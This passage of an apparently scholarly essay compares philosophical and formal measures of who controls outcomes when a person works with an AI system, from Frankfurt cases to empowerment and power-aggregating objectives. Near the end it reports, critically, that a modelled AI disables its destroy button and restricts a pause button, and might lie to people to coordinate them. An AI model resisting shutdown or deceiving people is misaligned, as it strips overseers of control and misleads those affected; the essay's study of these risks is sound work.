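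Critics also disagree about which side begs the question. The philosopher Carl Ginet made Jones's responsibility depend partly on whether Jones could have prevented the sign. Loutensock, in *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, objects that this begs the question, since being able to prevent the sign is itself an alternative. Frankfurt's case faces a similar objection. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even in a deterministic world, but rejects Frankfurt's case as support for it. The paper argues that the story gives people who start from the common-sense principle no good reason to give it up.

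*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) takes both alternatives and causation into account. It proposes that an agent should first minimise the probability of a bad outcome, and only then the probability of causing it. Suppose plan 5 will hurt somebody. With the standby AI in place, plan 5 is certain whichever button the person presses, so the first aim gives no guidance. To meet the second aim, they should press a different button, because under Halpern's definition they cause plan 5 by pressing 5 but not by pressing 3. That is a reasonable basis for blaming someone who pressed 5 on purpose, even though pressing another button would not have made anyone safer.

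### Guidance control and regulative control

Fischer and Mark Ravizza turned Frankfurt's point into a theory of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They imagine Sally taking a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, and the instructor, who wants the car to go right, leaves his controls alone. If she had started to go another way, he would have taken over and turned right. Sally has *guidance control* because her own steering makes the car go right, but she lacks *regulative control*, which also requires the power to make it go somewhere else. Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only guidance control.

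Regulative control resembles empowerment calculated with the other agent's policy fixed. Sally has 0 bits of empowerment over the car's direction, just as the person at the panel has 0 bits over the plan. Guidance control is closer to Halpern's test, because it keeps the actual process in place and ignores what the instructor would have done. Fischer and Ravizza also consider what led to the button press, asking whether the process that produced the action is the agent's own and responds to reasons. When acting from that process, the agent must recognise reasons in a regular, intelligible way, and in at least one possible situation must act on a good reason for doing otherwise.

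The two tests can therefore give different results. Someone who presses 5 out of a compulsion that no reason could overcome is a cause of plan 5 under Halpern's definition, but lacks guidance control. A person who follows an adviser has guidance control only if sufficiently bad advice could lead them to reject it. We can't tell whether it could just from the fact that a different recommendation would have changed their choice.

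Mele thinks that requiring a person to respond to reasons in only one possible situation is too weak. He describes a man whose fear of open spaces is so strong that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. The man responds to one reason, but it seems wrong to say that he controls whether he goes to his daughter's wedding. A but-for test has a similar weakness, since a single alternative that changes the result is enough to pass it. Counting how many reasons would move a person captures some of what empowerment measures, although it varies the person's reasons rather than their available actions.

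### When nobody could have secured another result

Some computer scientists define responsibility in terms of alternatives. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) hold an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy guaranteed to prevent that outcome. They attribute the principle behind this definition to Frankfurt, although he stated it in order to reject it.

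Naumov and Tao's main example is a missile launch that requires an order from the president and then two officers turning keys simultaneously. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, since any of them could have prevented it. If the president gives the order and one officer refuses to turn the key, nobody is responsible for the missiles not launching, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch. Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap. They prove that, when everyone can see earlier moves, a procedure has no gaps if and only if every possible course of events includes a point where one agent could have guaranteed either outcome.

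The standby AI also leaves a gap in responsibility. Suppose it is free to intervene or not, but can only replace a press with plan 5. If the person presses 5, they are not responsible for plan 5, because the AI could have overridden any other press. The AI is not responsible either, because it could not have guaranteed a different plan.

This seems wrong about the officer who refused. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) offers a second kind of responsibility for decisions that agents make in turn. Its example is Montana's clemency procedure as of 2014. A board could deny a prisoner's request, which ended the matter, or recommend it, in which case the governor decided. When the board denies the request, it has no alternative in Naumov and Tao's sense, because it could not have guaranteed that the governor would agree. But it is responsible for *seeing to it* that the prisoner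 stays in prison. Seeing to a result requires an agent to be able to guarantee it from the start, keep that ability throughout, and make the move that removes the last chance of any other outcome.

The person is in the board's position, and the standby AI is in the governor's. If the person presses 5, they see to it that plan 5 runs. The AI does not, even if it would have overridden every other press. Shi argues that holding the governor responsible for a refusal he never had to make would amount to punishing a "thoughtcrime". If the person presses 3 and the AI replaces that choice, the AI is responsible in both senses and the person in neither.

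These results depend on treating the AI's intervention as a choice that could go either way. If the AI is a program that is certain to intervene, every branch of the game ends in plan 5. The person's press then doesn't remove the last chance of a different plan, because there was never such a chance, and under Shi's definition nobody sees to anything. Again, the person settles the outcome only in a model where the AI might have let a different press through.

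### Power over someone who already agrees

Political theorists have disagreed about similar cases in terms of power and freedom. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that one person, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B act in a way B otherwise wouldn't. He measured it by a difference in probability:

$$M = \Pr(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A acts}) - \Pr(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A does not act})$$

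For a result that either happens or doesn't, the size of this difference is the counterfactual effect. Dahl imagines a man on a street corner who silently commands every car to drive on the right. All the drivers do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway.

If we count running a plan as something the person does, and compare the standby AI's presence with its absence, Dahl's figure for its power over a person who always picks plan 5 is 1 − 1, or 0. For a person who picks each of the eight plans equally often, it is 1 − 1/8, or 7/8. The AI follows the same rule in both cases, but the figure also depends on the person's inclinations. By this measure, an AI can lose power over someone just because they come to prefer the plan it enforces.

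The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Liberty as Control* (1982) that liberty depends on more than who makes the decision. It can also matter that a person gets what they would have chosen, even when somebody else chooses. In an example he gave the following year, a doctor treats an unconscious accident victim. One treatment is slightly more effective, but researchers developed it through animal experiments, which the patient is known to oppose. A doctor who uses the other treatment because the patient would have wanted it serves the patient's liberty, although the patient controls nothing. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen explicitly required that whoever has control use it systematically in line with what the person would choose, and do so because the person would choose it.

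An AI could do this at the panel if it had another way to learn which plan the person would choose. We could then remove all the buttons. The table compares this AI with the standby AI and with an AI that obeys every press but could override any of them. In all three cases, the person is equally likely to want each plan.

| AI | Person's empowerment | Chance that the person gets the plan they want |
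|---|---|---|
| Overrides every choice but plan 5 | 0 bits | 1/8 |
| Obeys, but could override | 3 bits | 1 |
| Runs the plan the person would choose, with no buttons | 0 bits | 1 |

The AI in the bottom row gets the same empowerment score as the standby AI. Sen's condition distinguishes them, because a person facing the standby AI gets the right plan only by luck. The chain of inequalities that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved doesn't apply to the bottom row, because the goal affects the outcome through the AI and not through the person's actions. The plan contains 3 bits of information about the goal even though the person's empowerment is 0.

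The philosopher Philip Pettit gives reasons to worry about the lower two rows, although he wasn't replying to Sen and has defended much of Sen's view. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will. This idea underlies the guaranteed value that Oberman assigns to a person with an adviser. If each AI in the table could run any plan, each could defeat the person's wishes whenever its behaviour changed, so all three would have a worst-case score of 0.

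In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit builds on Isaiah Berlin's point that a prisoner can't become free merely by learning to want to stay in his cell. Pettit argues that, if this is so, the prisoner also can't become free merely by charming the guard into leaving the door open. A person who adapts to the standby AI by wanting only plan 5 is like the contented prisoner, and a person whose AI obeys only as long as they flatter it is like the prisoner who charms the guard. The flatterer's empowerment may be 3 bits when the AI's current policy is held fixed, but keeping it depends on the AI's disposition towards them.

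Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view that freedom is the absence of interference, answer that Pettit's cases matter because masters usually do interfere. They say that if there is no chance a particular master will interfere, the slave loses little or nothing from the master's ability to do so. Applied to an AI, this means averaging over what it will probably do instead of assuming the worst. Pettit's view has an advantage when nobody can estimate that probability. It also directs attention to whether someone can check or remove the AI, which none of the scores in the table includes. Its drawback, as with the gatekeeper, is that it gives the lowest score to every AI capable of interfering.

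### What people prefer in experiments

These arguments don't settle what people ordinarily mean by being in control, but two recent studies are relevant. In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) define the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that have not yet been announced. They propose a family of empowerment measures that take the best chance of reaching each possible next state and weigh those chances according to a number $\ell$. When $\ell$ is above 1, a few certain results count for more than many uncertain ones, and the reverse is true when it is below 1. When $\ell$ is 1, the measure counts distinct actions.

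For example, suppose a gold coin will appear on one of the eight outer squares of a three-by-three room. In one room, a player has two moves, and each always lands on its own outer square. In another, each of the two moves lands at random on one of three outer squares, and the two sets of three don't overlap. In both rooms, the player has 1 bit of ordinary empowerment and will collect the coin a quarter of the time if they pick the best move after seeing where the coin is. Someone prefers the reliable room if their $\ell$ is above 1 and the room with six possible squares if it is below 1.

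The researchers gave 71 people 132 choices between pairs of such rooms, drawn from a set of 12. The new family best explained the choices of 50 people and predicted more than 80% of those choices. A simple count of the available actions did best for 17 people, and a model with a separate value for each room did best for the other four. Of the 50, about two-thirds preferred possible results and a third preferred certain ones. Heitzig and Potham's individual power builds in a preference for certain results, which most of these 50 people did not share, at least when gold coins were at stake.

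People with a lower $\ell$ also tended to report a stronger belief that they control their own lives. The researchers say this finding needs more data, and the relevant pattern of answers accounted for only 11% of the variation in the questionnaires.

The experiments in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* compared control with variety. In one, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines turn stars into other stars. The first always produced the same size, whichever slot the star went into. The second produced a large, medium or small star to match the slot. The third produced sizes at random. Only the matching machine gives its user any empowerment, which is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The paper calls the machine with one result "controllable" because it is predictable, but its user has 0 bits of empowerment, like the person facing the standby AI.

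When the researchers added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose that slot on the matching machine. For work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults said they would keep the matching machine. For play, 59% of the adults still chose it, but the children's choices were split about evenly among the three machines.

In a second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine let the user control size while brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. To make bigger things, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the machine that controlled size. To make brighter things, 71% and 88% chose the one that controlled brightness. Both machines offered the same amount of controllable variety, so people also look for control over the feature they need.

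Both studies show that people can recognise useful options and often choose them. They are weaker evidence that people value options for their own sake, because anyone who wanted the gold or the right star had a practical reason to choose them. The question about play comes closer to testing that, and the children showed no clear preference when asked it.

Neither study included a second agent who could override or advise the participants, or asked anyone to judge who was in control. To test Frankfurt's case, researchers could let people choose plan 5 with a standby AI behind the panel, tell half of them about it, and ask everyone how much the result was their own doing. They could then ask separately how much control people had over what would happen, to see whether the two answers differ as the measures do.

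## Can one number say who is in control?

Some comparisons of power come out the same however we weigh options, goals or values. Suppose a person replaces a lamp switch that gives the wrong result one time in ten with one that does so one time in four. By choosing "on", choosing "off" or picking between them at random, they could give the lamp any chance of being on between 0.1 and 0.9 with the old switch, but only between 0.25 and 0.75 with the new one. The new range lies entirely inside the old one, so the person has lost some possibilities without gaining any.

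Oberman builds his account of power on comparisons like this. One situation $x$ gives an agent at least as much power as another, $x'$, if every future the agent can bring about in $x'$ is also available in $x$:

$$\mathcal{F}(x) \supseteq \mathcal{F}(x')$$

A future here means a probability distribution over outcomes. An equivalent test is whether the agent can do at least as well in $x$ as in $x'$, whatever they want. This ranking, called the dominance order, needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked, such as Oberman's example of one person who is wealthy but housebound and another who is poor but mobile.

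The emergency lever that works 40% of the time and never goes off by itself gives a pair with numbers.

| Device | Chances of "on" the person can choose | Best chance of "on" | Best chance of "off" | Counterfactual effect | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch that fails 1 time in 10 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 bits |
| Switch that fails 1 time in 4 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 bits |
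| Lever | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 bits |

Both measures must rank the better switch above the worse one. The counterfactual effect is the width of the range, and the better switch's range contains the worse one's, so it can't be narrower. Empowerment can't be lower either, because a person with the better switch could imitate the worse one by deliberately reversing about a fifth of their choices. Any measure that never falls when the set of futures grows will rank the better switch at least as high as the worse one.

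The lever and the worse switch each have an advantage that the other lacks. Ranking them requires weighing a guaranteed "off" against a better chance of "on". The counterfactual effect and empowerment weigh these differently, so they rank the two devices in opposite orders.

The dominance order can't settle every dispute about control. It doesn't rank the AI at the dam against the resident with the ornaments, because only the AI can cause a flood and only the resident can rearrange the shelf. It also compares only what agents could do. The standby AI and the gatekeeper that always runs plan 5 leave the person with the same single future, so the order ranks them equally, although Halpern's test distinguishes them by what happened.

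Some measures of options also violate the order. Oberman would accept Heitzig and Potham's metrics as alternatives to his own measure of a person's power if they respected it. But individual power can fall when a panel gains buttons and the person slips more often, even though the larger panel offers everything the smaller one did. The order assumes that people can use whatever is available to them.

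### Four conditions on a measure of power

To put a figure on how much power someone has lost, Oberman needs a number as well as an order. He sets four conditions for it:

- It must not depend on a probability distribution over what the person might want.
- It must reflect the ability to change outcomes, not how good the outcomes already are.
- It must be zero when the AI's messages have no effect, and match the power of an AI that acts directly when the person always complies.
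- It must allow a subtraction that gives the gap between what the person could have attained at the start and what they actually attain.

He applies these conditions to a measure called POWER, from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to know whether a capable AI would tend to seek power whatever its goal, and they defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. One assigns rewards to states at random, works out the best the agent could do, and averages over many such assignments:

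$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction puts the result on a per-step scale.

Suppose each plan at the panel leads to a permanent state whose reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A person with one possible plan has a POWER of 1/2, a person with two has 2/3, and a person with all eight has 8/9. The gatekeeper that replaces half of all presses with plan 5 lowers the last figure to about 0.69. POWER is therefore consistent with the dominance order in these cases.

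Oberman concludes that POWER fails the conditions on goals and on luck. It fails on goals because, if only plan 5 ever carries a reward, a person who can get nothing but plan 5 has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the reward distribution, and their theorems address this by comparing states across most such distributions. POWER fails on luck because a person with no choice at all still scores 1/2. If rewards ran from 9 to 10, that person would score 9.5 and a person with eight plans would score 9.89, so most of each score would come from how pleasant the world is.

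We could remove the luck by subtracting what the person would get on average from pressing buttons at random, but this can break the dominance order. Suppose someone values plans 1 and 3 at 1 and plan 2 at 0. With plans 1 and 2 available, they do better than random pressing by 1/2. When plan 3 becomes available too, the difference falls to 1/3, because the average from random pressing rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

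Empowerment meets the conditions on goals and luck but fails the one on loss, because a fall in bits doesn't show what a person can still attain by their own standards, as in the swapped interface case. Oberman keeps empowerment only as a sanity check. The dominance order meets every condition that applies to it, but it doesn't produce a number.

### Do the conditions favour Oberman's own measures?

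They do to some extent. The condition about messages and compliance makes sense only for an AI that gives advice. No single measure of Oberman's meets all four conditions either. He uses the AI's greatest possible deviation to meet the condition about messages and compliance, and the person's guaranteed value to meet the one about loss. Empowerment could also be combined with another measure in this way, because an adviser's empowerment over the plan is 0 bits when nobody follows the advice and 3 bits when the person always does.

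Oberman has a good reason to prefer total variation for the AI's half. If an adviser can shift probabilities by at most 0.05 in a round, it can lower the person's chance of reaching any goal in that round by at most 0.05. A limit in bits gives weaker protection, because an adviser with only 0.01 bits of empowerment might still change the probability of an outcome by nearly 0.12 by switching from one message to another.

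The condition on goals is less demanding than it looks. Oberman avoids a distribution over goals by calculating the loss only for the goal the person had at the start, which an evaluator then has to know exactly. Turner and colleagues allow a distribution that puts all its weight on one reward function. POWER then measures how well the agent can do on that reward function, which is nearly the same as Oberman's figure for what the person could have attained alone.

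Oberman's number also depends on luck when it is calculated for only one goal. Suppose a person wants plan 5 and follows an adviser's recommendation 60% of the time. Their guaranteed value is 0.4, because the adviser could recommend something else. Now an AI disables the other seven plans. The adviser can no longer divert the person from plan 5, so their guaranteed value rises to 1, although they have lost every alternative. Oberman's full definition would reveal the loss because it gives a guaranteed value for every goal a person might have. But that is a long list of numbers, and it ranks one situation above another only when all the numbers agree.

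### Different scores for the person and the AI

Oberman scores the person by what they can still secure and the AI by how far it could push events off course, so the AI's ability to cause damage counts as power. If we instead scored the AI by how well things could go with it present, a useless adviser to a resourceful person would score highly. Scoring the person by how much events had changed would miss the effect of a message that changes nothing now but removes options later.

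The drawback is that the two scores are not comparable. The guarantee is an amount of value and the deviation is a difference in probability, so neither their sum nor their difference is meaningful. In the example with tasks A and B, at a reliance of 0.6, the person's guarantee of 0.4 and the AI's deviation of 0.6 add up to 1, as shares of control would, only because A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. If B were worth 0.9, the guarantee would be 0.94 and the deviation would still be 0.6.

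An evaluator can still measure how much a person's guarantee has changed and track whether the AI's deviation grows. But the evaluator can't tell from the two scores which party has more control, or whether the AI gained as much as the person lost.

To compare the person's control with the AI's, we need to measure both in the same way. We could measure how much each can change the probability of task A while the other's behaviour stays the same. This gives 0.4 for the person and 0.6 for the AI, whatever B is worth. That supports the claim that the AI has more influence over the task, but it leaves out how much the person stands to lose. If the person can choose whether to follow advice, their score rises to 1 while the AI's stays at 0.6. The scores then add up to more than 1, so they can't be read as shares of control.

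### Power as the AI's objective

Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to act on a single number. They begin with the individual power of each person $h$, written $\mathrm{Pow}_h$, and combine it across people:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi\,\mathrm{Pow}_h(s)}$$

This form follows from a list of requirements. Everyone counts equally, and an increase in anyone's power raises the total. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one also raises it. Adding somebody with unlimited power makes no difference to the total, because the aim is to detect disempowerment.

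The exponent $\xi$ sets how strongly the aggregate penalizes inequality. When $\xi$ is 1, two people with 3 bits of power each have an aggregate power of 2 bits. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the aggregate drops to 0.91 bits, although the sum is still 6. Four people with 3 bits each have an aggregate of only 1 bit, so the aggregate falls when equally powerful people join the population. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in large applications.

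The formula gives some protection to a person's last bit of choice. If $\xi$ is 1 and everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to one other person can make up for reducing someone to 0, but gains to two others can, once each has more than 2 bits. A higher $\xi$ extends the protection. At 3, even unlimited gains to seven others aren't enough. In a large population, though, gains to enough other people can always outweigh one person's loss.

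Two further steps combine aggregate power over time and over uncertain futures. The first adds up a penalty for low power along one possible course of events, where $k$ counts the steps from now:

$$Z = \sum_{k\ge 0} \gamma_r^{k}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}$$

The second averages over every course that events might take:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[Z^{\rho}\right]$$

The factor $\gamma_r$ discounts later power, $\eta$ penalises power that varies over time, and $\rho$ penalises uncertainty. The requirements allow three forms for each of these two steps, and Heitzig and Potham choose the ones that penalise inequality and risk. Including the discount and exponent inside individual power, the final number depends on six settings. The AI favours actions that raise $L$ but does not always take the one that raises it most, because the formula may omit something important about power.

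### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the consequences, several of them attractive, in small theoretical models and have not yet reported experiments. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and makes mistakes at the same rate when confirming it, while each step of delay reduces attainment by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, attainment is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again when the answers differ, attainment is 0.964, and with two confirmations it is 0.958. The AI would therefore usually ask once. An AI that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment is calculated as if the person made no mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's AI would also make binding commitments about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

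The way the AI handles being switched off is more worrying. In one model, a person has more power with the AI's help than without it, and the AI decides whether to enable a pause button and a button that destroys it. Each working button adds 1 bit to the person's power. The AI usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. In an example where the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without, the AI leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven.

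That threshold seems far too generous. The proof raises the person's power to a negative exponent, whereas the objective raises 2 to a negative multiple of that power. Under the objective as defined, with $\xi$ and $\eta$ both equal to 1, the AI accepts the pause button only if it thinks the chance of a pause is less than about one in a thousand. This is because the objective penalizes power that varies over time, and it penalizes even a brief drop of 10 bits very heavily. The AI would accept pauses much more readily if its help added only one or two bits.

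Another assumption of the model is that the AI's help increases the person's power. People most need a pause button when the AI is wrong about this, but an AI that overestimates its usefulness would be the most reluctant to provide one. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that inaccurate models could lead to "wishful thinking" and call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach.

They also expect, without a formal analysis, that the AI might mislead people about each other. Suppose two neighbours would each help to dig a well only if they thought the other would. By falsely telling each that the other had already agreed, the AI could get them both water and raise their attainment. One remedy they suggest is to penalise the AI for any gap between what people believe about others and what its own model predicts.

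Finally, the formula does not include the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that does research and shares its findings, some of which only it can understand. This increases human power but may increase the AI's power more. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem. But it matters to the question of who is in control, because $L$ could increase every year while people's influence relative to the AI declined.

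### Two scores instead of one

An evaluator who only wants to describe a situation can avoid some of these problems by reporting separate scores for potential and exercised control. The score for potential control could be the person's empowerment with the AI's policy held fixed, and the score for exercised control could be the AI's counterfactual effect compared with the person acting alone. In the table, the person is equally likely to want each of the eight plans, except with the standby AI, where they always want plan 5. The AI's effect is the average over the plans they might want.

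| Situation | Person's empowerment | AI's counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI | 3 bits | 0 |
| Adviser that always recommends plan 3, with a person who always follows | 3 bits | 7/8 |
| Standby AI that would replace anything but plan 5 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Gatekeeper that always runs plan 5 | 0 bits | 7/8 |

Empowerment alone can't distinguish the obedient AI from the adviser, or the standby AI from the gatekeeper. The counterfactual effect alone can't distinguish the obedient AI from the standby AI, or the adviser from the gatekeeper. The two scores together distinguish all four.

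*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* also separates potential from exercised influence, but measures both for the person. Its capacity margin is the person's empowerment minus the information their actual behaviour sends into the world. The margin can be large without anything being wrong, since someone with four possible goals needs at most 2 bits to pursue them. It can also be small when the person is not in control. Someone who always follows an adviser that recommends each plan equally often has a margin of 0 bits, although the adviser determines every choice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that none of their quantities is the amount of control a person exerted, which is a reason to measure exercised influence with a counterfactual comparison.

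Even with both scores, we can't tell some cases apart. The AI with no buttons that runs whatever plan the person would have chosen gets 0 bits and an effect of 0, just like the standby AI. To distinguish them, we would have to add the attainment of each plan, which is 1 for all eight plans with the first AI but 0 for seven of them with the standby AI. A large effect can also be welcome. A navigator that finds a better road changes the route as much as one that sends the driver past a sponsor's shop, so the evaluator should also report whether the change helped the person get what they wanted.

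Adding or averaging the two scores would bring back the problem of weights. Without weights, one situation ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both scores, so some pairs are again unranked. A regulator could still reach a decision by requiring at least 2 bits of empowerment and an effect of at most 0.1, without setting how many bits a given effect is worth.

### What to state with the scores

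Neither score means much without four further facts: the outcome measured, the behaviour held fixed, the baseline and the model of chance. For the gatekeeper that replaces one press in ten with plan 5, the outcome is which plan runs, the behaviour held fixed is the AI's actual policy, the baseline is the person running the plan alone, and the model of chance assumes the person can't tell in advance when a replacement will happen. The table changes one of these at a time.

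| What we change | Person's empowerment | AI's counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.56 bits | 0.0875 |
| The outcome is the destination, with plans 1 to 4 going to the coast and 5 to 8 to the mountains | 0.76 bits | 0.05 |
| The AI behaves as badly as it can and replaces every press | 0 bits | 0.875 |
| The baseline is no AI and no other way to run a plan | 2.56 bits | 1 |
| A light warns the person before each replacement | 2.70 bits | 0.0875 |

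Only the warning light and the worst-case behaviour involve a different machine or different conduct. The other changes are choices of description, and they can move the AI's effect from 0.05 to 1. A developer could therefore meet or fail the regulator's limit of 0.1 with the same gatekeeper, depending on the description. A regulator that sets a limit also has to specify the outcome and the baseline, and test how the AI responds to buttons that people rarely press, because the empowerment figure depends on all eight buttons.
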